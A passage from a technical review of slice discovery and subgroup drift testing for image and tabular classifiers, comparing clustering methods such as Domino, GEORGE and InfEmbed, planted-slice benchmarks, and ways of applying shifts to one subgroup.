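The subtraction works only if the surroundings vary within each class. If every photograph of one kind of tank shows snow, the class average also contains snow, and subtracting it removes the feature the researcher was looking for. Alblas and colleagues expected variety to help for this reason. Their military images, many cut from a few videos, had less varied surroundings than the dog photographs, and the descriptions of the resulting clusters overlapped. The method also needs the correct class of every image. A labelled test set provides this, but a deployed system would have to subtract the average of the predicted class, which is the wrong average whenever the classifier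 makes a mistake.

Alblas and colleagues compared several ways of compressing and clustering the dog embeddings and kept the combination with the highest silhouette score, which measures how much closer points are to their own cluster than to others. They therefore used UMAP followed by HDBSCAN rather than k-means. HDBSCAN finds dense regions and can leave isolated points out of every cluster. That suits a search for unusual conditions, but a slice rule must also cover the points left out, if only by placing them outside the slice.

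### Fixing membership before the shift

A tester must decide which examples belong to the slice before altering any of them, because altering an image changes its embedding and may change which centre is nearest. In the earlier example of points on a line, with k = 4, a shift that lowers the minority's value from 12 to 9.5 makes the centre at 8.33 the nearest. If the tester then reassigns the altered points, the minority's cluster becomes empty and a majority cluster grows from 30 points to 40, so a covariate shift inside one slice looks like a prevalence shift.

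The problem is harder to notice when only some of the examples move. Suppose a slice has 100 images and a blur lowers the model's accuracy on them from 90% to 70%. The 40 images that the blur changed most now lie nearest to another cluster's centre, and the model gets only 20 of them right. It gets 50 of the remaining 60 right, so the tester measures an accuracy of 83% and reports a fall of 7 points instead of 20. The measured fall will usually be too small, because the images that move furthest in the embedding space are likely to include many that the model now gets wrong.

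When generating drift, Lamaakal and colleagues avoid this by always applying their membership rule to the original input. In practice, the tester tags each example in the slice and computes accuracy from those tags, even if the embeddings later change.

None of the studies discussed here measures how many examples change cluster under a shift, but there is some indirect evidence that many could. Alblas and colleagues added disturbances such as motion blur, snow and rain to some images, and on the dog photographs their clustering could pick out the altered images. A disturbance strong enough to shape the clusters is probably strong enough to move an image from one frozen cluster to another. Testers could easily check this by assigning the altered images to the frozen centres and counting how many no longer match their tags.

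This count would also help anyone building a monitor, because a deployed system never receives the unaltered versions of its inputs. When no attribute is recorded, Lamaakal and colleagues' monitor uses k-means clusters as slices, so it may put some of the drifting examples in the wrong slice. Zhang and colleagues reuse their description of each cluster from the earlier batch of data, which at least keeps the reference fixed.

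### Methods that use the model's errors

K-means on ordinary embeddings groups examples regardless of whether the model predicts them correctly. Slice discovery methods use the model's errors, so they need correct labels as well as predictions. Most of them search directly for groups on which the model performs badly.

GEORGE (Sohoni and colleagues, 2020) reduced the model's embeddings to two dimensions and clustered each class separately, according to *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026). A trained classifier tends to place different classes far apart, so clustering them all together might simply reproduce the classes. GEORGE then treated the clusters as stand-ins for unknown subgroups and trained the model to do better on the worst of them. Spotlight (d'Eon and colleagues, 2022) searched for dense regions of the embedding space where the model's loss was high.

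*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used CLIP-style embeddings, on the theory that a network trained on images together with text would produce groups that people could recognise. It fits a mixture model, which gives each example a probability of belonging to each cluster, jointly to the embeddings, the correct labels and the predictions of the classifier being tested. Two photographs of an empty sky can therefore go into different slices if the classifier wrongly predicts a bird in only one of them.

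Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a model and a known weak slice. In some, the slice was rare, making up 1% to 10% of its class. Domino found the slice in 36% of all combinations, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Under their formal definition, a slice is found if most members of some returned group belong to it, even if the group misses most of the slice. That is acceptable for diagnosing a weakness but not for a test meant to alter the whole subgroup.

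Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) returned to k-means with InfEmbed, introduced in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*. They wanted each slice to contain errors with the same cause, which they defined in terms of the training data. The influence of a training example on a test example is the estimated change in the test example's loss if the model were retrained without that training example. Listing the influence of every training example on each test example would produce very long lists, so InfEmbed compresses them into short vectors whose dot products give the influences, then runs k-means on these vectors.

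If one considers only the model's last layer, the similarity between two test examples is roughly

[(y − p) · (y′ − p′)] × [x · x′],

where x is the last-layer embedding, y is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, and p is the list of predicted probabilities. Suppose the model gives a tumour patch only a 10% chance of being a tumour. Then y − p is (0.9, −0.9). For another patch with the same mistake, the first bracket is 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.62. For a tumour patch that the model classifies correctly with 90% probability, it is 0.18, and for a healthy patch that the model calls a tumour with 90% probability, it is −1.62. So the method tends to group mistakes of the same kind, provided the images also look similar to the model. Examples that the model gets right with great confidence all have vectors close to zero and are hard to tell apart.

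Wang and colleagues also offered a way to avoid choosing k. The user specifies a maximum accuracy and a minimum size, for example under 60% and over 50 examples. The algorithm splits the data into a few clusters with k-means, keeps any that meet both criteria, and keeps splitting the others until they are too small.

The method of Yu, Zou and colleagues, in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, known as MCSD, dispenses with cluster centres. It connects each example to its nearest neighbours in an embedding space and gives each example i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. It then chooses the weights to maximise

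Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ qᵢⱼ, with Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ αn.

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i, qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is one of i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of examples. The first sum favours examples the model gets badly wrong, and the second favours examples that are neighbours of one another. The slice consists of the examples with the highest weights. Since α limits the slice's share directly, a researcher can ask for a 5% slice without guessing which k would produce one. But the weights apply only to the examples already in the calculation, so deciding whether a new example belongs to the slice takes an extra step.

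CB-SLICE works with concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that first predict concepts people understand, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then predict the label from those concepts alone. Konforti and colleagues object that many earlier methods relied on a separate language model to explain errors, and that such explanations may have little to do with how the classifier reached its answer. In a concept bottleneck model, one can switch a concept on or off and see how the prediction changes. CB-SLICE uses this to find the concepts that matter most when the model fails, then groups the misclassified examples by their scores on those concepts. It explains a slice by finding the concepts that most affect which examples fall into it.

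CB-SLICE groups only misclassified examples, so the model's accuracy on its slices is always zero and no shift could lower it. A tester could still use its explanation of a slice, for instance by defining a new slice as all images with dark skin, including those the model classifies correctly. Rare slices are at a disadvantage in CB-SLICE's ranking because it multiplies each slice's score by 1 − exp(−N/τ), where N is the slice's effective size and τ is a constant that the user sets. A slice with N = τ/10 keeps about 10% of its score.

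A slice chosen for its errors needs a fresh baseline before it is used in a drift test. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on each of 40 clusters, with 50 examples per cluster. By chance, its measured accuracy on the worst cluster will be around 80%. If a researcher picks that cluster, applies a shift to new data from it and finds 80% accuracy, the shift will seem to have had no effect, although accuracy fell by 10 points. Measuring the model on new, unaltered examples from the same cluster would bring the baseline back to about 90%. Slices chosen without looking at errors don't have this problem. They are also better suited to testing whether a model that works well on a small group will continue to do so, because they weren't picked for the model's failures.

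## Checking whether a cluster is a real subgroup

Bissoto and colleagues found a cluster, A10, that only partly matched the patients with pacemakers. Before calling such a cluster "pacemaker patients", a researcher should ask three questions. Do the examples share a property that a person can name (coherence)? Does the cluster contain most of the examples with that property (completeness)? Does the model perform worse on all examples with the property, including those outside the cluster (confirmed underperformance)?

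How much each answer matters depends on the purpose. A hospital looking for existing weaknesses needs to confirm that the model does worse on the whole subgroup. In a drift test, the model may start out doing well on the slice because the researcher hasn't introduced the shift yet. But if the result is meant to describe pacemaker patients, the slice has to contain most of them and few other people.

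### A bad cluster inside a normal subgroup

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical model that is right on 90% of images of zebras with people. A method that searches for errors could return only the other 10%, and the model would then appear to fail on all images of zebras with people.

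A less extreme case is more likely to mislead. Suppose a test set has 200 images of zebras with people, and the model gets 180 of them right, which matches its 90% accuracy on the other images. A slice discovery method returns a cluster of 25 of these 200 images.

| Images of zebras with people | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the cluster | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| Outside the cluster | 175 | 175 | 100% |
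| All | 200 | 180 | 90% |

Every image in the cluster shows zebras with people, so the cluster is coherent. But it contains only 12.5% of all the images of zebras with people, and the model has no particular problem with such images. Collecting more of them to retrain the model would probably be a waste of time.

Applying the same clustering rule to new images may not expose the mistake. If the rule uses the true labels and the model's predictions, as in many slice discovery methods, it will again select mostly images the model got wrong, so accuracy will again be low. The researcher has to measure accuracy on all the new images of zebras with people, whichever cluster they fall in.

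K-means can produce a similar effect without using any labels. In a model's own embeddings, the cats it mistakes for dogs lie close to the dogs. The model will have low accuracy on a cluster of those cats even if they have nothing else in common.

### What people see in the clusters

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measured how often people draw correct conclusions from clusters like these. They trained a model to detect objects in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and studied five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they took four clusters from Domino and four from PlaneSpot, a method that compresses the model's embeddings to two dimensions and clusters them together with the model's confidence. As a baseline, they added four groups of randomly chosen errors per object, for 60 groups in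 all.

The participants were 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 groups without knowing where the groups came from. For each group, a participant looked at 20 images with the errors marked, described the kind of image the model seemed to do badly on, such as "broccoli on pizza", and selected the images that matched the description. Three participants saw each group, and together they all wrote 180 descriptions.

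Johnson and colleagues then looked for more images that fitted each description. They used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by similarity to the description and picked out up to 40 that matched it. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 points lower than on a comparison sample of the same object. They dropped 44 descriptions for which they found fewer than 15 matching images.

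| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The figure for random errors was still 35% because the kinds of image that a model handles badly are overrepresented among its errors, so a person who looks at 20 errors will sometimes notice one of these kinds.

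Coherence did not predict whether a description was correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images in a Domino or PlaneSpot cluster were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of those clusters. People also disagreed about what the images in a cluster had in common. All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the clusters, and all three descriptions differed for 30%.

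The checking method also has a weakness, because CLIP tends to rank clear, typical photographs first. The model detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 images closest to "a photo of broccoli" but in only 58% of all broccoli images, so Johnson and colleagues also used CLIP to choose the comparison sample. In a small trial with five descriptions, a different way of ranking the images lowered the model's accuracy on the matching ones from 47% to 30%. This 17-point drop is nearly as large as the 20-point threshold, so some individual verdicts are probably wrong, but the order of the three sources stayed the same in every variant they tried.

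Automatic captions were much worse than human descriptions at identifying images a classifier gets wrong. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) took Domino's clusters for two image classifiers, used language models to caption them, and tested the classifiers on 50 new images per caption. They first had to discard 62% of the captions from one captioning method and 33% from the other, because these made no sense ("a photo of setup by banana") or left out the object being tested. On images that matched the remaining captions, the stronger classifier failed 8.6% and 7.3% of the time for the two methods. It failed 1.3% of the time with a generic caption such as "a photo of a broom", so Domino had found somewhat harder images. But the failure rate was 28.5% with descriptions written by people who could try out their ideas on the classifier. This comparison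 slightly favors the people, because Gao and colleagues kept only their five most failure-prone descriptions for each object.

One of Domino's captions described a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom. The caption was a sensible description of the cluster, but the classifier failed on only 10% of new images that matched it.

Domino's 73% in the human evaluation is consistent with these results, because people wrote the descriptions in that evaluation and the model was weaker. It missed between 17% and 42% of the objects, so there were more real weaknesses to find.

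### Tests with planted slices

In a planted-slice test, the researcher makes a model fail on a known group, hides the group's labels from the slice discovery method, and checks whether the method recovers the group. This can reveal a missed group, which checking descriptions one by one can't do because nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses.

Eyuboglu and colleagues built Domino's 1,235 test settings in this way, from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. To make models fail on a slice, they made a subclass rare in the training data, correlated the correct label with another feature, or gave part of the slice wrong labels. They kept a trained model only if its accuracy on the slice was at least 10 points lower than elsewhere. A trained model can have other weaknesses, and a method gets no credit for finding those, so they also simulated models whose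 errors outside the planted slice were random. They used each method to search for slices in validation data, then scored it on separate test data.

That score was precision at ten, the fraction of a cluster's ten highest-ranked examples that belong to the planted slice. For each slice, the researcher uses the cluster that scores best. With simulated models on photographs, CLIP embeddings averaged 0.57, 9 points more than embeddings from a network trained on images alone. With trained models, these two kinds of embeddings did equally well, and both beat the tested classifier's own embeddings by nearly 15 points. The classifier's embeddings came much closer to the other two when the failure was due to a correlation, probably because a model that relies on a feature has to represent it. For that kind of failure, grouping the photographs by correct label and predicted label did better than Domino's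 clustering.

These results date from 2022, and the test was lenient about missing members of a slice. Plumb and colleagues set a stricter test using artificial pictures of coloured shapes. They generated every feature of the pictures, so they knew all of the model's weaknesses. They counted a planted slice as found only if at least 80% of it was covered by clusters that each drew at least 80% of their members from it. Two clusters, "zebras with people" and "zebras without people", can therefore together count as finding the slice "zebras".

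Plumb and colleagues' method, PlaneSpot, found 88% of the planted slices, and Domino found 64%. On photographs from COCO, PlaneSpot found 48% and Domino found 38%, even though the researchers lowered both thresholds to 50%. Methods did worse when a model had several weaknesses. On the photographs, they also did worse on narrow groups such as "elephants with people" than on broad ones such as "zebras", which suggests that minority subgroups are hard to find by clustering.

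Deliberately training a weakness into a model doesn't always work either. Plumb and colleagues gave every photograph in the chosen groups the wrong training label, yet the model learned all the intended weaknesses in only 65 of 90 attempts. It learned weaknesses in narrow groups less often, so the remaining tests overrepresented broad groups. It is also unclear whether a weakness caused by wrong labels resembles one that arises naturally.

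Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, ran planted-slice tests on chest X-rays to compare embeddings. They adapted Domino's clustering to use the image, the radiologist's report, the recorded metadata, or some combination of these. They planted three failures:

- **Correlation:** in the training data for a classifier of collapsed lungs, support devices such as tubes mostly appeared in patients without the condition.
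- **Rare slice:** only 2% of the enlarged hearts in the training data appeared in side-view X-rays.
- **Noisy labels:** among frontal X-rays with an abnormal finding, 30% had the wrong label.

Each test ran 100 times, with 1,000 training images and 300 test images. The table gives the average precision at ten for some of the embeddings. The baseline is the share of all misclassified images that had the planted attribute.

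| Embedding | Correlation | Rare slice | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Report and metadata | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Metadata only | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Baseline, no clustering | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The image-only result of 0.62, about twice the baseline, is better evidence that clustering can find an unrecorded rare slice than the 0.91 for metadata. The metadata included whether an X-ray was frontal or from the side, so a researcher who had it could define the slice directly, without clustering. With noisy labels, image embeddings did no better than the baseline, and more than half of the metadata-only runs produced no valid cluster.

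Two features of the design make success easier than in practice. Liu and colleagues reported only the best of up to five clusters, but a user without the hidden labels could not tell which one was best. They also made the planted group 20% of every test set. Ten random images would then score 0.20 on average, but the best of five such draws would score about 0.35. If side views had been as rare among the enlarged hearts in the test set as in training, a test set of 300 could have contained at most six of them, and no method could have scored above 0.6.

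### What precision at ten leaves out

A cluster gets a perfect precision at ten if its ten highest-ranked examples all belong to the planted slice. It can get this score whether it contains 12 examples or 5,000, and even if hundreds of the slice's members are outside it.

Konforti and colleagues report that on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water, Domino scored 0.53 on the top ten images for a standard network. But only 5% of all the images in the matched clusters belonged to the groups it was supposed to find. The quality of the top ten can therefore be a poor guide to the whole slice, which is what a drift test would alter.

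Ordinary k-means did badly even on the top ten, never scoring above 0.21 on any of the four datasets. Konforti and colleagues suggest this is because k-means ignores the model's errors. They also chose the number of clusters by silhouette score, which doesn't guarantee enough clusters to separate a rare group.

A cluster that lies entirely inside the planted slice can still have low recall. For example, one containing 12 of the slice's 200 members is 100% pure but has 6% recall. Konforti and colleagues deliberately leave completeness out, arguing that rewarding it would favour large clusters that mix several distinct failures. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give another reason in *GH-ESD*. A method may split one annotated slice into several or merge several into one, so recall depends heavily on how the researcher matches clusters to slices.

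Low recall spoils the comparison in a drift test. If the slice contains only 40% of pacemaker patients, the other 60% stay unaltered and are counted in the comparison group, which is supposed to contain only patients without pacemakers.

A cluster can also contain nearly all of a subgroup but consist mostly of other images. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, tested their method GEORGE with several random seeds. In every run, one cluster contained at least 91% of the waterbirds on land, but only 19% of that cluster was guaranteed to be waterbirds on land. The training set has 56 such birds, so a cluster at both minimums would contain about 51 of them among roughly 270 images. Blurring every image in this cluster would affect more than four other images for every waterbird on land.

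### Testing the named property

The first safeguard is to look for clusters in one part of the data and test them in another. Yu and colleagues point out that neural networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so the few errors there are a poor guide to how a model will do on new data. The search should therefore use held-out data, and the test should use a second held-out set.

Statisticians face the same problem when they look for patients who benefit from a drug. *Chiseling* (2025) describes a difficult trade-off between discovering such a subgroup and validating it. *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning* (2025) simulated using the same data for both. With linear regression, 95% intervals contained the true effect far less than 95% of the time. Bayesian models generally did well if their assumptions were right. Splitting the data between search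 and test needs no such assumptions, but *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies* (2026) notes that it can make real subgroups harder to find because each part is smaller. This problem is worst for rare subgroups. If a dataset has 60 pacemaker patients, an even split leaves 30 for the search and 30 for the test.

Before opening the test set, the researcher should write down the property in words. Someone then labels the test examples for it, preferably without seeing the model's predictions. Suppose 100 of the test X-rays show pacemakers, the cluster's rule selects 80 X-rays, and 60 of those show pacemakers. The cluster is 75% pure and contains 60% of the subgroup. Comparing the model's accuracy on all 100 pacemaker X-rays with its accuracy on the others then shows whether it does worse on these patients.

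This labelling takes a lot of work when the property is rare. For text, a tool like SemSlicer can label a whole dataset, and Yang and colleagues recommend this because automatically discovered slices are often incomplete. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) instead asks a person whether particular examples belong to a slice, choosing those a classifier is least certain about. In its experiments on toxic comments, this could give about the same accuracy as labelling the full training set.

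If the test set has too few examples, the researcher has to collect new ones, as Gao and colleagues did. The new examples should come from the same source as the data the model will receive. If they come from a web search instead, the comparison group should come from the same search, because photographs found online may be clearer than those from, say, a car's camera.

A researcher should also repeat the discovery with other seeds and embeddings. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered images of skin lesions, about 70% of their runs produced a cluster of mostly harmless lesions that had needed a biopsy to diagnose, so a single run could easily have missed it. The choice of embedding mattered even more for blond men in CelebA. With the classifier's own embeddings, GEORGE's cluster had a purity of at least 14% and a recall of at least 88%. With embeddings from a large pretrained image network,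 these figures were 93% and 68%.

Published scores for the same method also vary. Zhang and colleagues report a precision at ten of 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds, while Konforti and colleagues report 0.53. One likely reason is that Konforti and colleagues took their validation images from the training data, where waterbirds on land are very rare. The dataset's official validation set doesn't have this imbalance.

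Zhang and colleagues propose a further check for properties that come in degrees. A model that handles both images and text scores how well each object fits a description, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". If the description captures a real weakness, errors should become more common as the score rises. This check improved the F1 score for identifying real slices by an average of 3.7% over a simple cutoff on the error rate. The main version uses the steepest rise in any window of examples. A window may contain as few as five examples, so some of these rises could be due to chance. A variant that required a statistically significant correlation did about equally well (0.78 against 0.77) and seems safer. Neither version suits yes-or-no properties, such as whether a patient has a pacemaker.

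### When an imperfect cluster is good enough

A cluster can arguably be useful without matching a subgroup. An engineer who sees 60% accuracy in a cluster has a reason to look further, whatever the cluster contains.

Sohoni and colleagues provide good evidence for this. On Waterbirds, a standard model was 97.3% accurate overall, 63.3% accurate on its worst true subgroup and 76.8% accurate on the worst of GEORGE's clusters. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair, the corresponding figures were 95.7%, 40.3% and 56.7%. In both cases the clusters revealed a serious problem that the average had hidden, although they understated it by 13 to 16 points. SemSlicer's imperfect slices were also useful warnings.

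Neither overall accuracy nor accuracy on a poorly matched cluster can be used as the accuracy for a subgroup. Suppose pacemaker patients make up 40% of a cluster, and a model is 90% accurate both for them and for the other patients. If blurring every image lowers the cluster's accuracy to 82%, accuracy for the pacemaker patients is 82% if the blur affected everyone equally, but 70% if it affected only them.

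## Applying a shift to one slice only

Once a researcher has fixed which examples belong to the slice, the next step is to alter those examples and leave the others alone. Let g(x) be 1 if the input x belongs to the slice and 0 if it doesn't, and let T(x; α) be a transformation such as a blur. The intensity α runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full change). The model then receives

x′ = T(x; α) if g(x) = 1, and x′ = x if g(x) = 0.

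Every example keeps its original label y.

Keeping the old labels makes sense only if they are still correct. A strong enough blur could hide a tumour from a pathologist too, and an error on such a patch would be weak evidence of a fault in the model. Testers can check the labels by asking people to label a sample of the altered images.

If a classifier never changes and judges each image separately, its accuracy on a slice is the same whether only that slice is altered or every image is. A researcher who needs only that accuracy can therefore blur the whole test set once and compute the result for each slice. Restricting the change to one slice matters for overall accuracy, for monitors, which receive a mix of altered and unaltered inputs, and for models that keep learning. For example, Lamaakal and colleagues' system can adjust the model to make its predictions on the latest 256 inputs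 more confident. If only a 15% slice has shifted, about 85% of those inputs are unaltered, so the adjustment may do little for the slice.

### Severity, scope and schedule

Two tests can use the same slice and the same kind of blur, yet differ in how strongly they blur each image, how many images they blur and when they start. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, control these settings separately. Their benchmark uses a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. The table has no column of real outcomes, so they invented two labelling rules and switched some rows from one rule towards the other. The expected share of labels that change is roughly

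ᾱ × σ × φ × δ,

where ᾱ is the average of α over the whole stream, σ is the severity, φ is the scope (the share of rows exposed to the change), and δ is the share of rows on which the two rules disagree, about 57%. With sudden drift, their strong setting changes 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.60 × 0.57, or about 10.3% of labels. Their weak setting changes 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.10 × 0.57, or about 0.57%.

The weak setting has a third of the strong setting's severity and a sixth of its scope. If a monitor detects the strong drift and misses the weak one, nobody can tell whether the change was too mild or affected too few rows. A test of slice size should therefore hold severity constant. Pullu and colleagues' record-keeping is a better example to follow. For every row, they store whether the change could have affected its label, how large the expected effect was, and whether the label did change.

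The schedule describes how α changes over time. Lamaakal and colleagues use three:

- **Sudden:** α is 0 before the onset time t₀ and 1 from then on.
- **Gradual:** α = 1 / (1 + exp(−ρ(t − t₀))), an S-shaped curve that is steeper when ρ is larger.
- **Recurring:** α = ½(1 + sin(2πt/P)), a wave that repeats every P steps.

The recurring formula doesn't contain t₀. It starts at α = ½, reaches 1 after a quarter of a period and is 0 only for an instant, after three quarters. An episode that follows it has no unaltered opening stretch, although Lamaakal and colleagues say every episode begins with one. A tester could fix this by holding α at 0 until the onset and starting the wave from its lowest point.

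### One patch inside the slice and one outside

For tissue images, Lamaakal and colleagues blend each patch in the slice with a restained copy of itself:

T(x; α) = (1 − α)x + α × (restained x).

Suppose a pixel in a patch inside the slice and a pixel in a patch outside it both have a brightness of 200, and full restaining would lower each to 120. Lamaakal and colleagues don't give a value for ρ, so suppose it is 0.02, with t₀ at step 450. The table shows what the model would receive if the patches arrived at different times.

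| Step | α | Pixel inside the slice | Pixel outside the slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.02 | 199 | 200 |
| 350 | 0.12 | 190 | 200 |
| 450 | 0.50 | 160 | 200 |
| 550 | 0.88 | 130 | 200 |
| 650 | 0.98 | 121 | 200 |

The researcher could also make the shift gradual by choosing patches at random. At step 450, they could toss a coin for each patch in the slice, fully restain it on heads and leave it alone on tails. The pixel would then be either 120 or 200, rather than the blended value of 160. Lamaakal and colleagues' general formula, which mixes a normal and a shifted distribution in proportion to α, describes this coin-toss version, but their formula for tissue images describes blending.

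The two versions have the same average brightness at each step but can affect accuracy differently. Suppose the model classifies every patch in the slice correctly until the blend passes 60%. At step 450, blending causes no errors, while the coin toss causes errors on half the slice. Later, at α = 0.88, the model gets the whole slice wrong under blending but still gets 12% right under the coin toss.

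Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, use "gradual" only for drift in which old and new conditions coexist for a while and chance decides which applies to each example. They call a continuous change "incremental". In their tests, the probability of altering an example rises linearly from 0 at the start of the drift to 1 at its end. Usage varies between papers, so a tester should give the formula as well as the name.

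The S-shaped schedule also complicates measuring detection delay, because t₀ is the middle of the change. In the table, α reaches 0.12 a hundred steps before t₀, so a monitor could correctly raise an alarm then. But Lamaakal and colleagues measure delay only from t₀, so that alarm wouldn't count as a detection. Cerqueira and colleagues avoid this problem by recording the start and end of the drift separately and accepting any alarm from the start onwards.

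The other problem is rounding. For DomainNet, Lamaakal and colleagues multiply α by 5 and round up to get a corruption level. The S-shaped curve never quite reaches 0, so even at the first step of the example, where α is about 0.0001, the level is 1. If the code follows the formula, every image in the slice is slightly corrupted from the start, and the test has no clean period before the drift. Setting α to exactly 0 before a stated start time would fix this.

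### The episodes in Drift2Act

Lamaakal and colleagues' system, Drift2Act, estimates what type of drift is under way before it chooses a response. They trained it to do this on 200 artificial episodes per dataset. Each episode has 1,500 steps with one input per step, and the drift begins at a random point between steps 300 and 600. About a third of the episodes contain subgroup drift, and the others change the inputs or the labels without singling out a slice. A subgroup drift episode with a sudden onset and a 15% slice contains roughly 135 to 180 altered images.

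The transformation depends on the dataset. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue patches from several hospitals, the researchers change the stain colours and brightness. They set the strength to 0.9 for subgroup drift and 0.6 when they change every image. On DomainNet, they add blur or noise to the images in the slice. On CIFAR-10, they reduce the number of colours and change the contrast.

These strengths make it hard to compare local and global drift. If the model loses more accuracy on the Camelyon17 slice than it does when all patches change, the stronger stain may fully explain the difference. The comparison is even harder on CIFAR-10, where global drift uses noise, motion blur or brightness, a different kind of shift from the one applied to the slice. DomainNet allows the fairest comparison, because the slice receives the same corruptions at the same levels as all images do under global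 drift.

The episodes also play only a small part in the study's main results. In the main tests, the Camelyon17 stream moves from one hospital to another, and the DomainNet stream moves between styles such as sketches and paintings. Only the CIFAR-10 stream includes a shift confined to a slice, and it combines this with two other kinds of drift. The slice-only shift therefore affected the main results for Camelyon17's tissue images only through the system's training.

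### Two descriptions of the same slices

Lamaakal and colleagues describe the subgroup episodes twice in their appendix, and the descriptions disagree about every dataset.

| | Earlier description | Later description |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, share | 10% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10, slice | A set of classes or an embedding cluster | Two classes |
| CIFAR-10, change | Blur, noise, brightness or similar | Fewer colours, different contrast |
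| Camelyon17, slice | Patches with little tissue | A small embedding cluster |
| Camelyon17, strength | Twice the global strength | 1.5 times the global strength |
| DomainNet, slice | A small k-means cluster | One object category |
| DomainNet, change | Only the edges remain visible | Blur or noise |

The later description sets the share at 15% for all three datasets, though two whole CIFAR-10 classes would make up 20%. A reader can't be sure which description matches the episodes the researchers ran, because both are presented as covering the episodes behind the same two parts of the system. The later one might take precedence because it is presented as giving the "exact transformations".

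Someone repeating the work could get different results depending on which description they followed. The choice of slice also affects what a result means. Patches with little tissue form a group that a pathologist can recognise, while an embedding cluster might mix several kinds of tissue. A cluster could give Drift2Act an advantage, because its monitor can also check k-means clusters for drift.

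Even the difference between a 10% and a 15% slice matters. Lamaakal and colleagues estimate from the episodes that retraining after subgroup drift reduces the model's overall error rate by 9.5 percentage points. If all of that improvement comes from the slice, the error rate inside it must fall by at least 63 points for a 15% slice and 95 points for a 10% slice. A 95-point fall would mean that the model went from getting almost everything in the slice wrong to getting almost everything right. Improvement on the other images probably doesn't explain much of the 9.5 points, since the estimated benefit of retraining when nothing has drifted is only 1.2 points.

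The simplest remedy is to publish the code that generates the episodes, with a list of the examples in each slice. Random seeds alone wouldn't show whether the slice was a category or a cluster. The published record should also include the values of ρ and P and the source of the reference window. That window needs 2,048 inputs, more than a whole episode contains, so it has to come from somewhere else.

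### Changing labels inside a slice

Giobergia and de Alfaro tested DriftInspector on Adult and CelebA. In each run, they chose a subgroup at random and altered the data for some of its members. On Adult, they flipped the income label from high to low or the reverse, and controlled the severity by varying the fraction of people affected. On CelebA, they blurred photographs more or less strongly to control the severity.

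They divided the test half of each dataset into 30 equal batches. The first ten have no alterations, the next ten have steadily more, and the last ten stay at a fixed level. For the main results, they compared five of the first ten with five of the last ten, so these results measure a jump between two stable conditions even though the stream changes gradually.

Flipping labels has a predictable effect. If a model has accuracy a on a slice with two possible labels, and the researcher flips a randomly chosen fraction f of them, the new accuracy will average

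a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f.

A model with 90% accuracy falls to 50% when half of the labels flip and to 10% when all of them do. A model with 60% accuracy falls to 50% and 40%. The more accurate model loses more because it had more correct answers to lose. Label flips can test whether a monitor detects a failure of known size, but they can't show which model is more robust. A blur can be used to compare robustness because its effect depends on the model.

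Adult has only label changes and CelebA has only blur, so a difference between their results could come from the data or from the type of drift. Applying both changes to one dataset would help separate the two causes.

Giobergia and de Alfaro's subgroups overlap, so a shift applied to one can also alter members of others. They therefore calculated the fraction of altered members in every subgroup, instead of treating one as drifted and the rest as normal, and checked whether DriftInspector ranked the most affected subgroups highest.

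Giobergia and colleagues switch the rule that generates the labels instead of flipping labels at random. Their artificial loan applications have ten possible approval rules, and each run with drift uses two. Applicants outside the chosen subgroup always get the old rule, while those inside it get the new rule with a probability that rises along an S-shaped curve over 200 batches of 1,000 applications. The probability is about 12% in batch 50, 50% in batch 100 and 88% in batch 150.

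A change of rule is more realistic than random label flips because it affects similar applicants in similar ways, as when a lender raises the income it requires in a few zip codes. But its severity is harder to control. Two randomly chosen rules may give the same answer for most people in the subgroup, so hardly any labels change even though the run counts as one with drift. Missing such a drift is a much smaller failure than missing one that reverses every decision. Recording how often the two rules disagree inside the subgroup, as Pullu and colleagues do for their whole table, would let a researcher tell these cases apart.

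### Changing which cluster supplies the data

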